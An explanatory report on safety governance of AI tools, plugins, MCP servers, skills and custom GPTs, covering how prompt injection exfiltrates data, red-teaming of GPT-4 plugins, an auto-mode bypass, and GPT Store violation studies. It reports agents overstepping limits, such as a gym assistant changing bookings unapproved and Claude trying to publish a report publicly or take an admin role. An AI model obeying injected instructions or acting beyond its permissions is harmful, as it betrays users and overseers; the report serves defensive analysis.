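# Safety governance of tools, plugins and custom deployments on AI platforms

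## How AI platforms are extended and where the risks enter

An AI platform is a product or programming interface through which a company offers an AI model and lets others build on it. Examples include ChatGPT and the interface through which businesses send text to Anthropic's Claude models and get text back. These are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one fragment (a "token") at a time. On its own, such a model can describe how to send an email but cannot send one. Since 2023, developers have worked around that limit by letting models call other software, letting outsiders supply more of that software, and letting customers reconfigure or retrain the model itself. Safety governance here means the rules and checks that determine who may add what, and what happens when an addition causes harm. Much of this work happens after the developer has tested the model,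 because that is when customers and outside authors make most of these additions.

### How a model that writes text comes to act

A developer building an application on a model writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The developer also describes each tool the model can use, giving its name, what it does, and the information it needs to run. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out.

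OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, uses a five-step weather lookup as its example. The application sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and a description of a weather tool. The model returns a request that names the tool and gives Paris as the location. The application runs the lookup. It then resends the whole exchange to the model with the result (25 degrees) added at the end. The model then writes a sentence for the user, or another tool call if the task needs one.

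The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sorts tools by where the code runs. The customer's own software runs most tools, and the model receives only the description and the result. Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search, and may do so several times before the customer's application receives an answer. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many such rounds. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. This definition seems right because it places the power to act in the software around the model. Depending on that software, the same model can be nearly harmless in one application and able to issue refunds in another.

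According to OpenAI's guide, the company inserts tool descriptions into the system message, so they reach the model as text, just as tool results do. Whoever writes a tool's description therefore has some influence over what the model does. Six cyber security agencies from five countries say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a persuasive description can be misleading.

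### Four ways to extend a model, and the parties involved

Built-in tools, such as web search and code execution, are the simplest addition because the platform's own staff write and run them.

Third-party extensions come in three main formats. ChatGPT plugins, introduced in 2023, gave the model a declared list of operations on the plugin developer's server. Servers built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in 2024, also offer defined operations, but they may run on the user's machine. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it judges them relevant. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that each format gave developers more freedom than the one before by removing some constraint.

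A customer can also configure a model by writing a system prompt, attaching files and choosing which tools to switch on. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged, so deleting the system prompt brings back the original model. Retraining, which platforms sell as fine-tuning, changes the weights, so the resulting model is no longer quite the one the developer tested.

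A single answer from an AI platform may involve five parties. Suppose a travel agency offers its customers a booking assistant. The model developer trained the model, and the platform operator runs the service through which the agency uses it. These are often the same company, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude on their own clouds. An extension author wrote the software that connects the assistant to a calendar. The agency is the deploying organisation, which chose the assistant's instructions, tools and permissions. The customer is the user. One party can hold more than one role. A programmer who installs a skill on a personal laptop is both deployer and user, and usually has no security department.

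OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. Instructions may come from OpenAI, from developers who build on the platform and from users, and each carries a level of authority. The model also receives text from extension authors and from any web page it reads. It learns to follow the chain of command through training, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it.

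### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison explains the idea well but is a poor guide to the remedy.

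David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs, which it supplies as data. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the CV. In databases, programmers solved this problem by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the engine cannot run that part as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to mark data, because the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the CV all become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

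Developers can train a model to give more weight to instructions from the right source, or wrap outside text in tags that label it as data. Both make attacks less likely to succeed. David C doubts that any defence will stop them entirely, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can persuade to use them. On this view, designers should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and design the system for that case.

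Willison separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. A developer who confuses the two may conclude that the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer, and leave the application's users open to theft by a third party.

### Why three tolerable permissions add up to a theft

An assistant may be able to read a person's email, read web pages and send messages. Each ability alone gives an attacker little chance to steal data. If the assistant can only read email, a hostile message might distort a summary, but the assistant can't send the emails anywhere. If it can only read web pages, it will eventually encounter hostile text but has nothing worth stealing. If it can only send messages, it sends only what the user typed.

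Suppose an AI application can fetch web pages, search the user's mail and send messages. The user asks for a summary of a web page on which a stranger has left an instruction telling AI assistants to find account details in the user's mail and pass them on. The application adds the page's text to the conversation, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the stranger's instruction from the user's request. The model may write a tool call that searches the mailbox, which adds the mail to the conversation as more text, and then another that sends this text to the stranger. The stranger doesn't need to guess a password, because every program acts within permissions the user granted.

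Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. By June 2025 Willison could list well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out. But a vendor can do that only inside its own product. People who connect tools from several developers can create the same combination themselves, and no single developer is in a position to notice.

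The three properties do not match the three permissions one to one, which makes the problem harder to see. A mailbox holds private data, but it is also a source of untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Requesting a web page can also send information out, because the web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. An assistant that can read mail and browse may therefore have all three properties, even without permission to send messages. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul got Claude's chat product to leak a user's name, home city and employer through its page-reading tool, even though Anthropic had restricted which addresses that tool could open. Anthropic has since tightened the restriction.

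Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session. In Meta's example, an email assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Any one of these restrictions is enough to break the attack chain. Meta defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, including any change the agent makes to an outside system as well as sending data out, so the rule covers damage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision. Useful assistants often do need all three, however, and Meta concedes that this safeguard fails if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

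### Misuse, attack and error

In data theft by prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. Two other kinds of harm involve the same tools but need different remedies.

One risk is misuse by the user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies imagine an agent that installs software updates and, for convenience, has been given write access to every file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

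*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces third-party attacks to either untrusted data or untrusted tools, such as an image-generation skill whose hidden code copies the user's keys. Checking that each tool call fits the user's request is not enough to prevent these attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a colleague, and a malicious line in a log file causes the agent to put passwords in the report. The user wanted the agent to do the debugging, writing and emailing, so each step fits the request. An attack also doesn't need to contain an instruction. For example, self-praise in a paper may sway an agent that reviews it. Qu and colleagues define the missing property as a requirement that added text with no bearing on the right answer should not change the agent's decision. They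 write this as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J(q, d) is the decision on request q after reading document d, and δ is the added text. None of the eleven existing defences they reviewed secured instructions, data flows, judgement and tools together, and even the stronger designs tended to assume that the tools were trustworthy.

The model can also act wrongly without anyone attacking it. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts a case that ABC News had reported that August. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company, all of which an automated check stopped. In one, a report failed to upload to an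 internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Official documents classify these risks differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses one heading, misaligned goals, for both an assistant that misunderstands its task and one that obeys a hostile website. This grouping makes sense for someone training a model, since the model pursues the wrong objective in both cases. It is less useful to someone assigning responsibility, who needs to know whether there was an attacker. NIST separates hostile data from the misbehaviour of uncompromised models, and its notice leaves out the use of agents for cyberattacks.

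### Where a control can act

A platform can first control who gets access by checking a customer's identity and purpose before offering a more capable or less restricted model. This mainly addresses misuse and does little to protect an honest customer whose assistant reads a page containing malicious instructions.

A platform can review an extension before listing it, but Li and colleagues found that the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review. They add that a skill's author need not declare what the skill will access, so even a user who runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) cannot tell whether the isolation suits the skill.

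Run-time controls limit what an agent may do when it acts, and they can help against all three risks. The basic control is least privilege, which gives software only the permissions its task needs. The six agencies want systems to check permissions at each call, since the reasons for an approval given at start-up may no longer hold. Many products ask the user for permission instead, but the evidence that this works is poor. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless,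 and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the gap between the testers and the automated check is very wide.

It is less clear how well such a check resists deliberate attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models with the check running, but the attacks had been tuned against an older model. Willison (2026) relates in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack with a self-reported success rate of 80%. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the check will stop an attacker who can keep trying.

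OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a blunter safeguard, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts how data can be sent out. For instance, browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Hostile text can still reach ChatGPT and spoil an answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot escape. Willison likes the design because the block does not depend on a model's judgement, but observes that the setting's existence implies weaker protection by default.

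Finally, an operator can detect harm and withdraw the extension or access that caused it. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating failed ones, since attackers usually need several attempts. Attacks made through a trusted agent are harder to detect because, as the six agencies warn, the logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things. Withdrawal protects later users but does not repair harm already done. The gym assistant, for example, could not reverse its own actions. In its notice, NIST asks how much progress anyone has made on undoing an agent's actions.

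## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to software written by other companies. (It reused the name in 2026 for a different product, a package that can hold MCP connections, skills or both, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*.) *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's launch post, presents them as a way to give a model information too recent or too personal to be in its training data, and to let it act at a user's request. Twelve companies built the first plugins, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and the travel search firm Kayak. OpenAI hosted two more itself, a web browser and a "code interpreter" that ran programs the model wrote.

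### How a request reached a plugin

To offer a plugin, an author needed a server that answered requests over the internet and two files describing it. The author published the first file, the manifest, at a fixed address on their own website. It contained the plugin's name, a contact address, a link to legal terms, the login method and two descriptions, one for people browsing the plugin store and one for the model. The second file, an interface description in the standard OpenAPI format, listed the operations the server offered and the information each one needed.

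*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses Kayak's plugin to show how a plugin worked once a user switched it on. ChatGPT first added Kayak's description for the model and its list of operations to the model's context, the text the model processes before answering. Users could not see this addition, according to OpenAI documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*. If the user then asked for a flight, the model identified Kayak's plugin as relevant from its description, selected the flight-search operation and filled in details such as the departure city. ChatGPT sent this request to Kayak's server, where Kayak's software ran the search and sent back data. The model used the data to write an answer.

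No plugin code ran on the user's computer, which ruled out many familiar attacks, but a plugin's author could change the software on the server at any time without OpenAI seeing it. *OpenAI API*, a developer's copy of the documentation from spring 2023, says that ChatGPT fetched the interface description for every request, so the list of operations could change too. Authors had to resubmit the manifest by hand if they changed it. OpenAI also required the interface description to be on the same web domain as the manifest, or on a subdomain, so that plugins could act only on resources their authors controlled.

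### OpenAI's tests and safeguards

Before launching plugins, OpenAI had staff and outsiders look for ways to abuse them, an exercise known as red-teaming. They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse the information they received.

Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, was one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Murgia (2023) reports in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that White used plugins to give the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, then found somewhere to have it made. OpenAI used such findings to block these answers before the public release. The test shows how a tool that is harmless by itself, such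 as a directory of manufacturers, can add to the danger of misuse.

OpenAI released plugins in stages, starting with a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list. At first, no more than 15 people could install a plugin that OpenAI had not reviewed. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers had access by May 2023.

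OpenAI restricted its own two plugins most tightly. The browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, so the model could not use it to make purchases or post comments. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. The restriction did not control what the browser read, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT pulls plug on Bing integration* reports that OpenAI later disabled browsing after people used it to get around paywalls. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the interpreter less useful but considered it the right initial trade-off.

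OpenAI relied on rules and a review before listing to govern other companies' plugins. Developers had to make their plugins ask the user to confirm any request that might change the user's data. Because this safeguard was built by the same developers it was meant to restrain, much depended on the review. OpenAI said it would reject plugins that acted without confirmation, but Johann Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, found that it did not seem to enforce this.

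The most detailed account of the review is *ChatGPT Plugin Review*, a blog post from CustomGPT.ai, which offered a tool for building plugins. Its author had about eight plugins approved after checks by both software and people. OpenAI rejected some at first because a description lacked final punctuation, a name was exactly 20 characters long, or the logo for a plugin about Abraham Lincoln showed another man. Such checks catch careless mistakes but don't show what a plugin's server does with the data it receives.

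Some GPT-4 testers were uneasy about plugins. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Murgia that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online, get into a bank account or send the police to someone's house, and called for much more robust safety evaluations first. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, worried about giving internet access to a system that had so far been "frozen". Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that testing had to continue after launch, because systems behave differently in real use, and proposed a public register of incidents. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before releasing them.

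### What 268 plugins could do

Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the manifests, interface descriptions and privacy policies of all 268 plugins listed in the store on 6 June 2023, and continued their analysis until the end of July.

The researchers began with attacks already known from websites, phone apps and smart-home devices, and kept those that the plugin design might allow. They assumed that users, plugins and the platform could each be the attacker or the victim. For example, a plugin might collect a user's data or attack another plugin, a user might flood a plugin's server with requests, or OpenAI might copy a plugin's data or send that plugin's customers to a rival. The researchers then read each plugin's files for signs that one of these attacks was possible, and tested the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT. They revised their list whenever they found a new kind of attack or learned that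 one could not work.

The researchers did not attack anyone, and they decided against submitting a hostile plugin to test OpenAI's review because it might have harmed real users. Their study therefore assesses the potential for harm. They stress that the risks they found may result from bugs, poor privacy practices or design limits, without any malice. They counted 37 plugins with capabilities that could be used to manipulate users, 35 that could harvest users' data and 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service.

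Some plugins asked for or received too much sensitive information. ChatSSHPlug, which let people manage their servers from ChatGPT, asked for a password or private key. Users who gave it one had to trust the developer's honesty and security. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, received a conversation that included login credentials, although its privacy policy said that it did not collect personal information. The developer of another plugin, Magic, had told ChatGPT that it did not need to ask for names or email addresses. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and health details before asking it to arrange a trip, ChatGPT sent all of this to Magic.

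Other risks came from the descriptions that plugin authors wrote for the model. The description for AMZPRO, a plugin that helped sellers write Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. When the researchers asked a question in Urdu with the plugin switched on, ChatGPT replied in English, even though it hadn't called AMZPRO. Expedia's description contained an instruction, partly in capitals, to use its plugin for any travel question. With two rival travel plugins also switched on, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking the user to choose. Expedia was competing for customers, but a hostile author could have used the same technique to intercept requests meant for another plugin.

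The store also listed two plugins called Upskillr, with identical code but different developers. The researchers could not establish whether the copy was malicious, because its server did not respond. In another test, the researchers asked for shoes with two shopping plugins switched on, and ChatGPT showed the same products from both shops. The links to one shop, Tira, did not work, and Tira appeared to sell only beauty and health products, so ChatGPT itself had very likely made up the results.

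Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which thanked them but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugin authors were at risk as well. At least one plugin author had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

Most of their recommendations come from phones and web browsers:

- The platform should host the plugins' code, so that it can review every update.
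- It should make plugins obtain permission before they use data or system resources.
- It should run each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined way to share information, because all the plugins a user switched on in ChatGPT shared one conversation.
- It should state its rules clearly and enforce them. OpenAI did not allow authors to charge for plugins, for instance, but PlaylistAI asked users for money.

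Separate sandboxes would probably have stopped AMZPRO from affecting unrelated answers. They would have helped less with Expedia, because the model has to read competing descriptions to choose between them.

The store had grown to 1,038 plugins by the time Yan and colleagues studied it, between November 2023 and April 2024. The links to legal terms were dead for 271 plugins, and 69 showed users details that differed from those in the manifest. The servers of 173 plugins returned valid data to requests that had not come from ChatGPT. That figure may overstate the problem, because 141 of these plugins declared no login requirement and some may have offered only public information. The other 32 are more worrying because they declared a login requirement, yet 24 returned data without a login and eight accepted an access token exposed in the manifest. OpenAI acknowledged the findings but considered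 them out of scope.

### The closure in 2024

By then OpenAI was phasing out plugins in favour of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT whose "actions" call outside servers in much the same way as plugins did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023 and emailed developers just before Christmas to suggest that they build GPTs instead. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April.

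OpenAI said it closed plugins because users and developers had adopted GPTs. Gizmodo suggests that security concerns may also have contributed, but offers no direct evidence. Low use is the better-documented explanation. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* reports that within about ten weeks of the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said plugins other than browsing lacked "product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. The publisher later took this account down at OpenAI's request.

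### Was the oldest design the most constrained?

Two years after the closure, Li and colleagues compared the 2023 plugins with MCP and skills on nine dimensions and rated security on eight of them. They rated a design "mitigated" if it prevents the problem, "partly exposed" if protection depends on the application behaving correctly, "exposed" if nothing enforces a limit, and "critically exposed" if the design also makes matters worse, for example by hiding the risk from the user. A rating given as a range means that products differ.

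| Dimension | 2023 plugins | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the instructions | Mitigated | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Separation of instructions from data | Mitigated | Partly exposed | Critically exposed |
| Binding declaration of what the extension uses | Mitigated | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Scope and duration of the user's approval | Mitigated | Exposed | Critically exposed |
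| Where the code runs | Mitigated | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to exposed |
| Isolation of running code | Mitigated | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly to critically exposed |
| Resources within reach | Mitigated | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly to critically exposed |
| Review before listing | Mitigated | Exposed | Exposed |
| Expertise needed to write one | High | Medium | Low |

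The 2023 plugins have the best rating in every row, which is too generous. Li and colleagues write that a plugin's author could not express instructions about behaviour outside the fixed format, but AMZPRO's author did so in the free-text description for the model. MCP is marked down because the model reads its tools' free-text descriptions, so the 2023 plugins should be marked down too.

The rating for separating instructions from data has a similar flaw. As Li and colleagues point out, a plugin's response could not add to the operations the model could call. The response could still influence the model, however. Iqbal and colleagues found that the plugin AI Agents returned a field of instructions for ChatGPT along with its data, which OpenAI's policy prohibited but the design did not prevent.

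The rating for review is based on the CustomGPT.ai post, which shows that a review took place but not that it was good at finding dangerous plugins. The rating for resources within reach is also misleading in some cases. ChatGPT could call only the operations that a plugin listed, but ChatSSHPlug's operations gave it access to the user's own server.

The nine dimensions also leave out how users linked plugins to their other accounts. Salt Labs, a security vendor's research arm, found three flaws that could have given attackers access to users' accounts on other services, according to SoS-VO's *Critical ChatGPT Plug-in Vulnerabilities Expose Sensitive Data*. One was in ChatGPT's own plugin installation process. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that such flaws were real but to be expected in a new technology.

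Even with these corrections, the 2023 plugins remain more constrained than skills. Their code ran on the developer's server, their operations came from a declared list, and users switched them on for one conversation at a time. These constraints may not explain why so few people used them. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the programming skill that developers needed, the restriction to fixed remote operations and the difficulty of describing procedures with many steps. But plugins lacked users rather than developers. Developers built more than a thousand plugins, and Gizmodo found that many developers preferred them to GPTs because plugins could do more.

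In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, the engineer Matt Rickard (2023) explains the plugins' lack of product-market fit by problems that have little to do with safety. GPT-4 often chose the wrong plugin or failed to combine several calls, and nobody had yet made a plugin that people felt they needed. He also thought that people who knew what they wanted could often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. Altman reportedly thought that companies really wanted ChatGPT inside their own apps, although they had believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT.

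There is some evidence that a safety constraint put people off. In the OpenAI forum thread *Are Custom GPTs replacing Plugins?*, Sascha found it "really cumbersome" to keep switching plugins on and off within a conversation. Li and colleagues consider this switching a strength because it limits how long a plugin has access. However, this is only one user's complaint, and the tools that people did use were among the most restricted. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, a response to Rickard, Willison reported using the browser and the code interpreter every day, while no third-party plugin had become a habit. Both tools were useful despite tight limits, since the browser could only read pages and the code interpreter had no internet access.

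## Custom GPTs and the GPT Store, 2023 to 2026

Custom GPTs replaced ChatGPT's plugins and were far easier to make, because builders could configure a version of ChatGPT by typing instructions into a form instead of running a server. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023 and opened a marketplace for them, the GPT Store, on 10 January 2024. Users had made more than three million by then, according to *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study of misuse in the store. GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules began to appear in the store within two days of its opening.

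### What a builder could change

The builder's instructions worked as a system prompt, setting the GPT's role, tone and limits. The builder could add up to 20 knowledge files as reference material, write sample questions, known as conversation starters, and switch on OpenAI's own tools, such as web search and image generation. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a GPT could reach outside services either through apps that the user had connected or through actions, which called a server of the builder's choice.

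Some of these settings had effects that a builder without technical training could easily miss. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) notes that users could download the knowledge files if the builder had switched on the code interpreter. Actions carried a risk for users. OpenAI does not let builders read conversations with their GPTs, but an action sends relevant parts of the user's input to an outside service, and OpenAI neither audits nor controls what that service does with them. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined such connections in 5,286 GPTs. Many of the services collected extensive personal data, often without proper disclosure in the GPT's privacy policy, according to a summary in *Towards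 Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025). However, Shen and colleagues found actions in under 3% of ordinary GPTs.

None of these settings changed the model's weights, so every GPT inherited the underlying model's abilities and refusal behavior. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves GPTs to a similar current one, so a GPT may behave differently after its review even if the builder has changed nothing. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many GPTs once used, from the last of them on 3 April 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

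### Review before listing

Before a GPT could appear in the store, it had to pass a review that combined automated and human checks. A GPT with actions also needed a privacy policy. After listing a GPT, OpenAI relied partly on users to report problems. Outsiders could not see a GPT's instructions or how OpenAI had assessed them, so they could judge the review only by the GPTs it approved.

User reports were a weak safeguard because most GPTs had few users. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical GPTs in the store, found that 86% had fewer than 100 conversations, 91% had no ratings, and one author had published 690 of them.

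Companies could set stricter limits for their own staff. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that administrators could block members from using outside GPTs that the workspace's owner had not approved. Actions in a workspace's own GPTs worked only with web domains on an approved list, and an empty list blocked all actions.

### A test of 782 GPTs

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether GPTs in the store followed three of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not allow GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", and it told builders not to compromise other people's privacy or use the platform for academic dishonesty. The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They found 821 GPTs, of which 782 completed the test.

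For each GPT, the researchers used GPT-4o to write requests that invited a violation, based on the GPT's title and description. OpenAI offered no programming interface to custom GPTs, so the researchers' software typed the requests into ChatGPT's website and recorded the answers. GPT-4o then labelled each answer compliant or not. OpenAI's one-line rules were too vague to apply consistently, so the researchers gave GPT-4o longer versions with explicit criteria.

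GPT-4o generated ten requests for each GPT, five of them direct and five disguised as fiction or role-play. The main test used only the direct requests. Three researchers had labelled 30 answers by hand, and their agreement was 0.126 for disguised requests and 0.826 for direct ones, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The judge achieved an F1 score of 0.975, a measure that combines the share of its flagged violations that were real with the share of real violations it caught. The score is based on only 40 answers, all labelled by one researcher, and the judge's labels differed from the researcher's about once. A judge with a 10% error rate would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

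In the main test, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) gave at least one violating answer. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many of each kind the search found. A GPT's popularity made almost no difference.

Rodriguez and colleagues classed a GPT as non-compliant if any of its five answers broke the rule. This criterion suits their aim of finding out whether a GPT could produce prohibited content, but it also makes a GPT more likely to be flagged the more questions it is asked. If each answer violates with probability p, n independent prompts flag the GPT with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A hypothetical GPT that breaks the rule in one answer out of ten (p = 0.1) would be flagged about 41% of the time with five prompts and about 57% with eight. The share of answers that broke a rule may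 therefore have been much lower than 58.7%.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless answers, then over five prompts it would flag about 12% of GPTs that gave only harmless answers. The low cybersecurity figure suggests that false alarms were rarer, at least in that category. Missed violations are also likely, and the researchers regard their result as a lower bound because longer conversations or disguised requests might have exposed more.

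I would put less weight on the romantic figure than its size invites.

The researchers counted romantic role-play on request as a violation, whereas OpenAI's rule applied to GPTs dedicated to companionship. Because the search terms included "relationship", the sample may have contained dating advisers that engaged in romantic role-play only when asked.

### How much came from the base model

To find out whether builders had caused the violations, the researchers gave the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, first with GPT-4 and then with GPT-4o. They could repeat 688 of the 782 sets.

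| Result for the same set of prompts | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both the custom GPT and the base model broke the rule | 348 | 348 |
| Neither broke the rule | 292 | 290 |
| Only the custom GPT broke the rule | 34 | 34 |
| Only the base model broke the rule | 14 | 16 |

The results matched in about 93% of cases. On these sets, 55.5% of custom GPTs broke a rule, compared with 52.6% for plain GPT-4. Customisation therefore seems to have slightly increased violations, but 94 sets are missing, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the missing sets to technical failures. Their totals imply that 77 of them belonged to GPTs that had failed the main test, so the comparison leaves out a disproportionate share of the violators.

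Individual cases show both influences. One of the most popular academic GPTs, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request, though its builder had apparently done nothing to encourage this. A cybersecurity GPT helped with a monitoring tool, refused when the request mentioned that the target had not consented, and helped again when the researchers omitted that detail. Several romantic GPTs, by contrast, adopted the persona of a partner or linked to similar chatbots elsewhere, which the base models did not do.

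Ogundoyin and colleagues also found that custom GPTs inherited some weaknesses from their base models and gained others through customization. They tried jailbreaks on 14,904 custom GPTs and eight OpenAI base models. The base models were generally more secure, but they shared several of the custom GPTs' weaknesses.

### Why a larger study found so few violators

Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using the 10,000 most common English words. They collected 755,297 GPTs and identified 2,051 (0.27%) that broke OpenAI's rules. Rodriguez and colleagues found a rate more than 200 times as high.

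Sampling explains part of the gap, since Rodriguez and colleagues searched for words likely to turn up violations, while Shen and colleagues tried to cover the whole store. The teams also defined violations differently. Shen and colleagues counted a GPT only if its name, description or conversation starters openly showed a prohibited purpose, so the document tool that wrote an essay would not have counted. Their list of prohibited purposes included pornography and erotic chat but not romantic companionship, the category in which Rodriguez and colleagues found violations in almost every GPT.

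A GPT could also be advertised for a prohibited purpose but fail to serve it. Shen and colleagues tried the conversation starters of GPTs they had classed as hate speech and got answers less than half the time.

Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each GPT's public text for signs of misuse. Two researchers then checked the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and kept only those that both considered misused. The team calls the result a conservative lower bound. They found no misuse in a random sample of 120 GPTs that the model had passed, but finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, roughly nine times the reported rate. They also cite an earlier manual review of 1,000 GPTs that found eight violators.

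A GPT's public text reveals little when its builder hides the GPT's purpose. In a separate scan of linked websites, Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs associated with 50 domains that several security vendors had marked as malicious. One builder made 21 GPTs on subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing and linked them to a site that appeared harmless but redirected visitors to a suspected phishing page, which a reviewer could have noticed only by following the link.

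The two rates therefore measure different things. Few GPTs advertised a prohibited purpose, but someone looking for a virtual girlfriend would have found one easily.

### OpenAI's response and the question of responsibility

Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI their first list of 1,804 reported GPTs on 11 September 2024, and OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them by 25 September. Five builders made new versions of GPTs that OpenAI had taken down, one of whom dropped the word "jailbroken" from the name.

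Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI their evidence. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone, including some that simulated romantic partners or helped students cheat.

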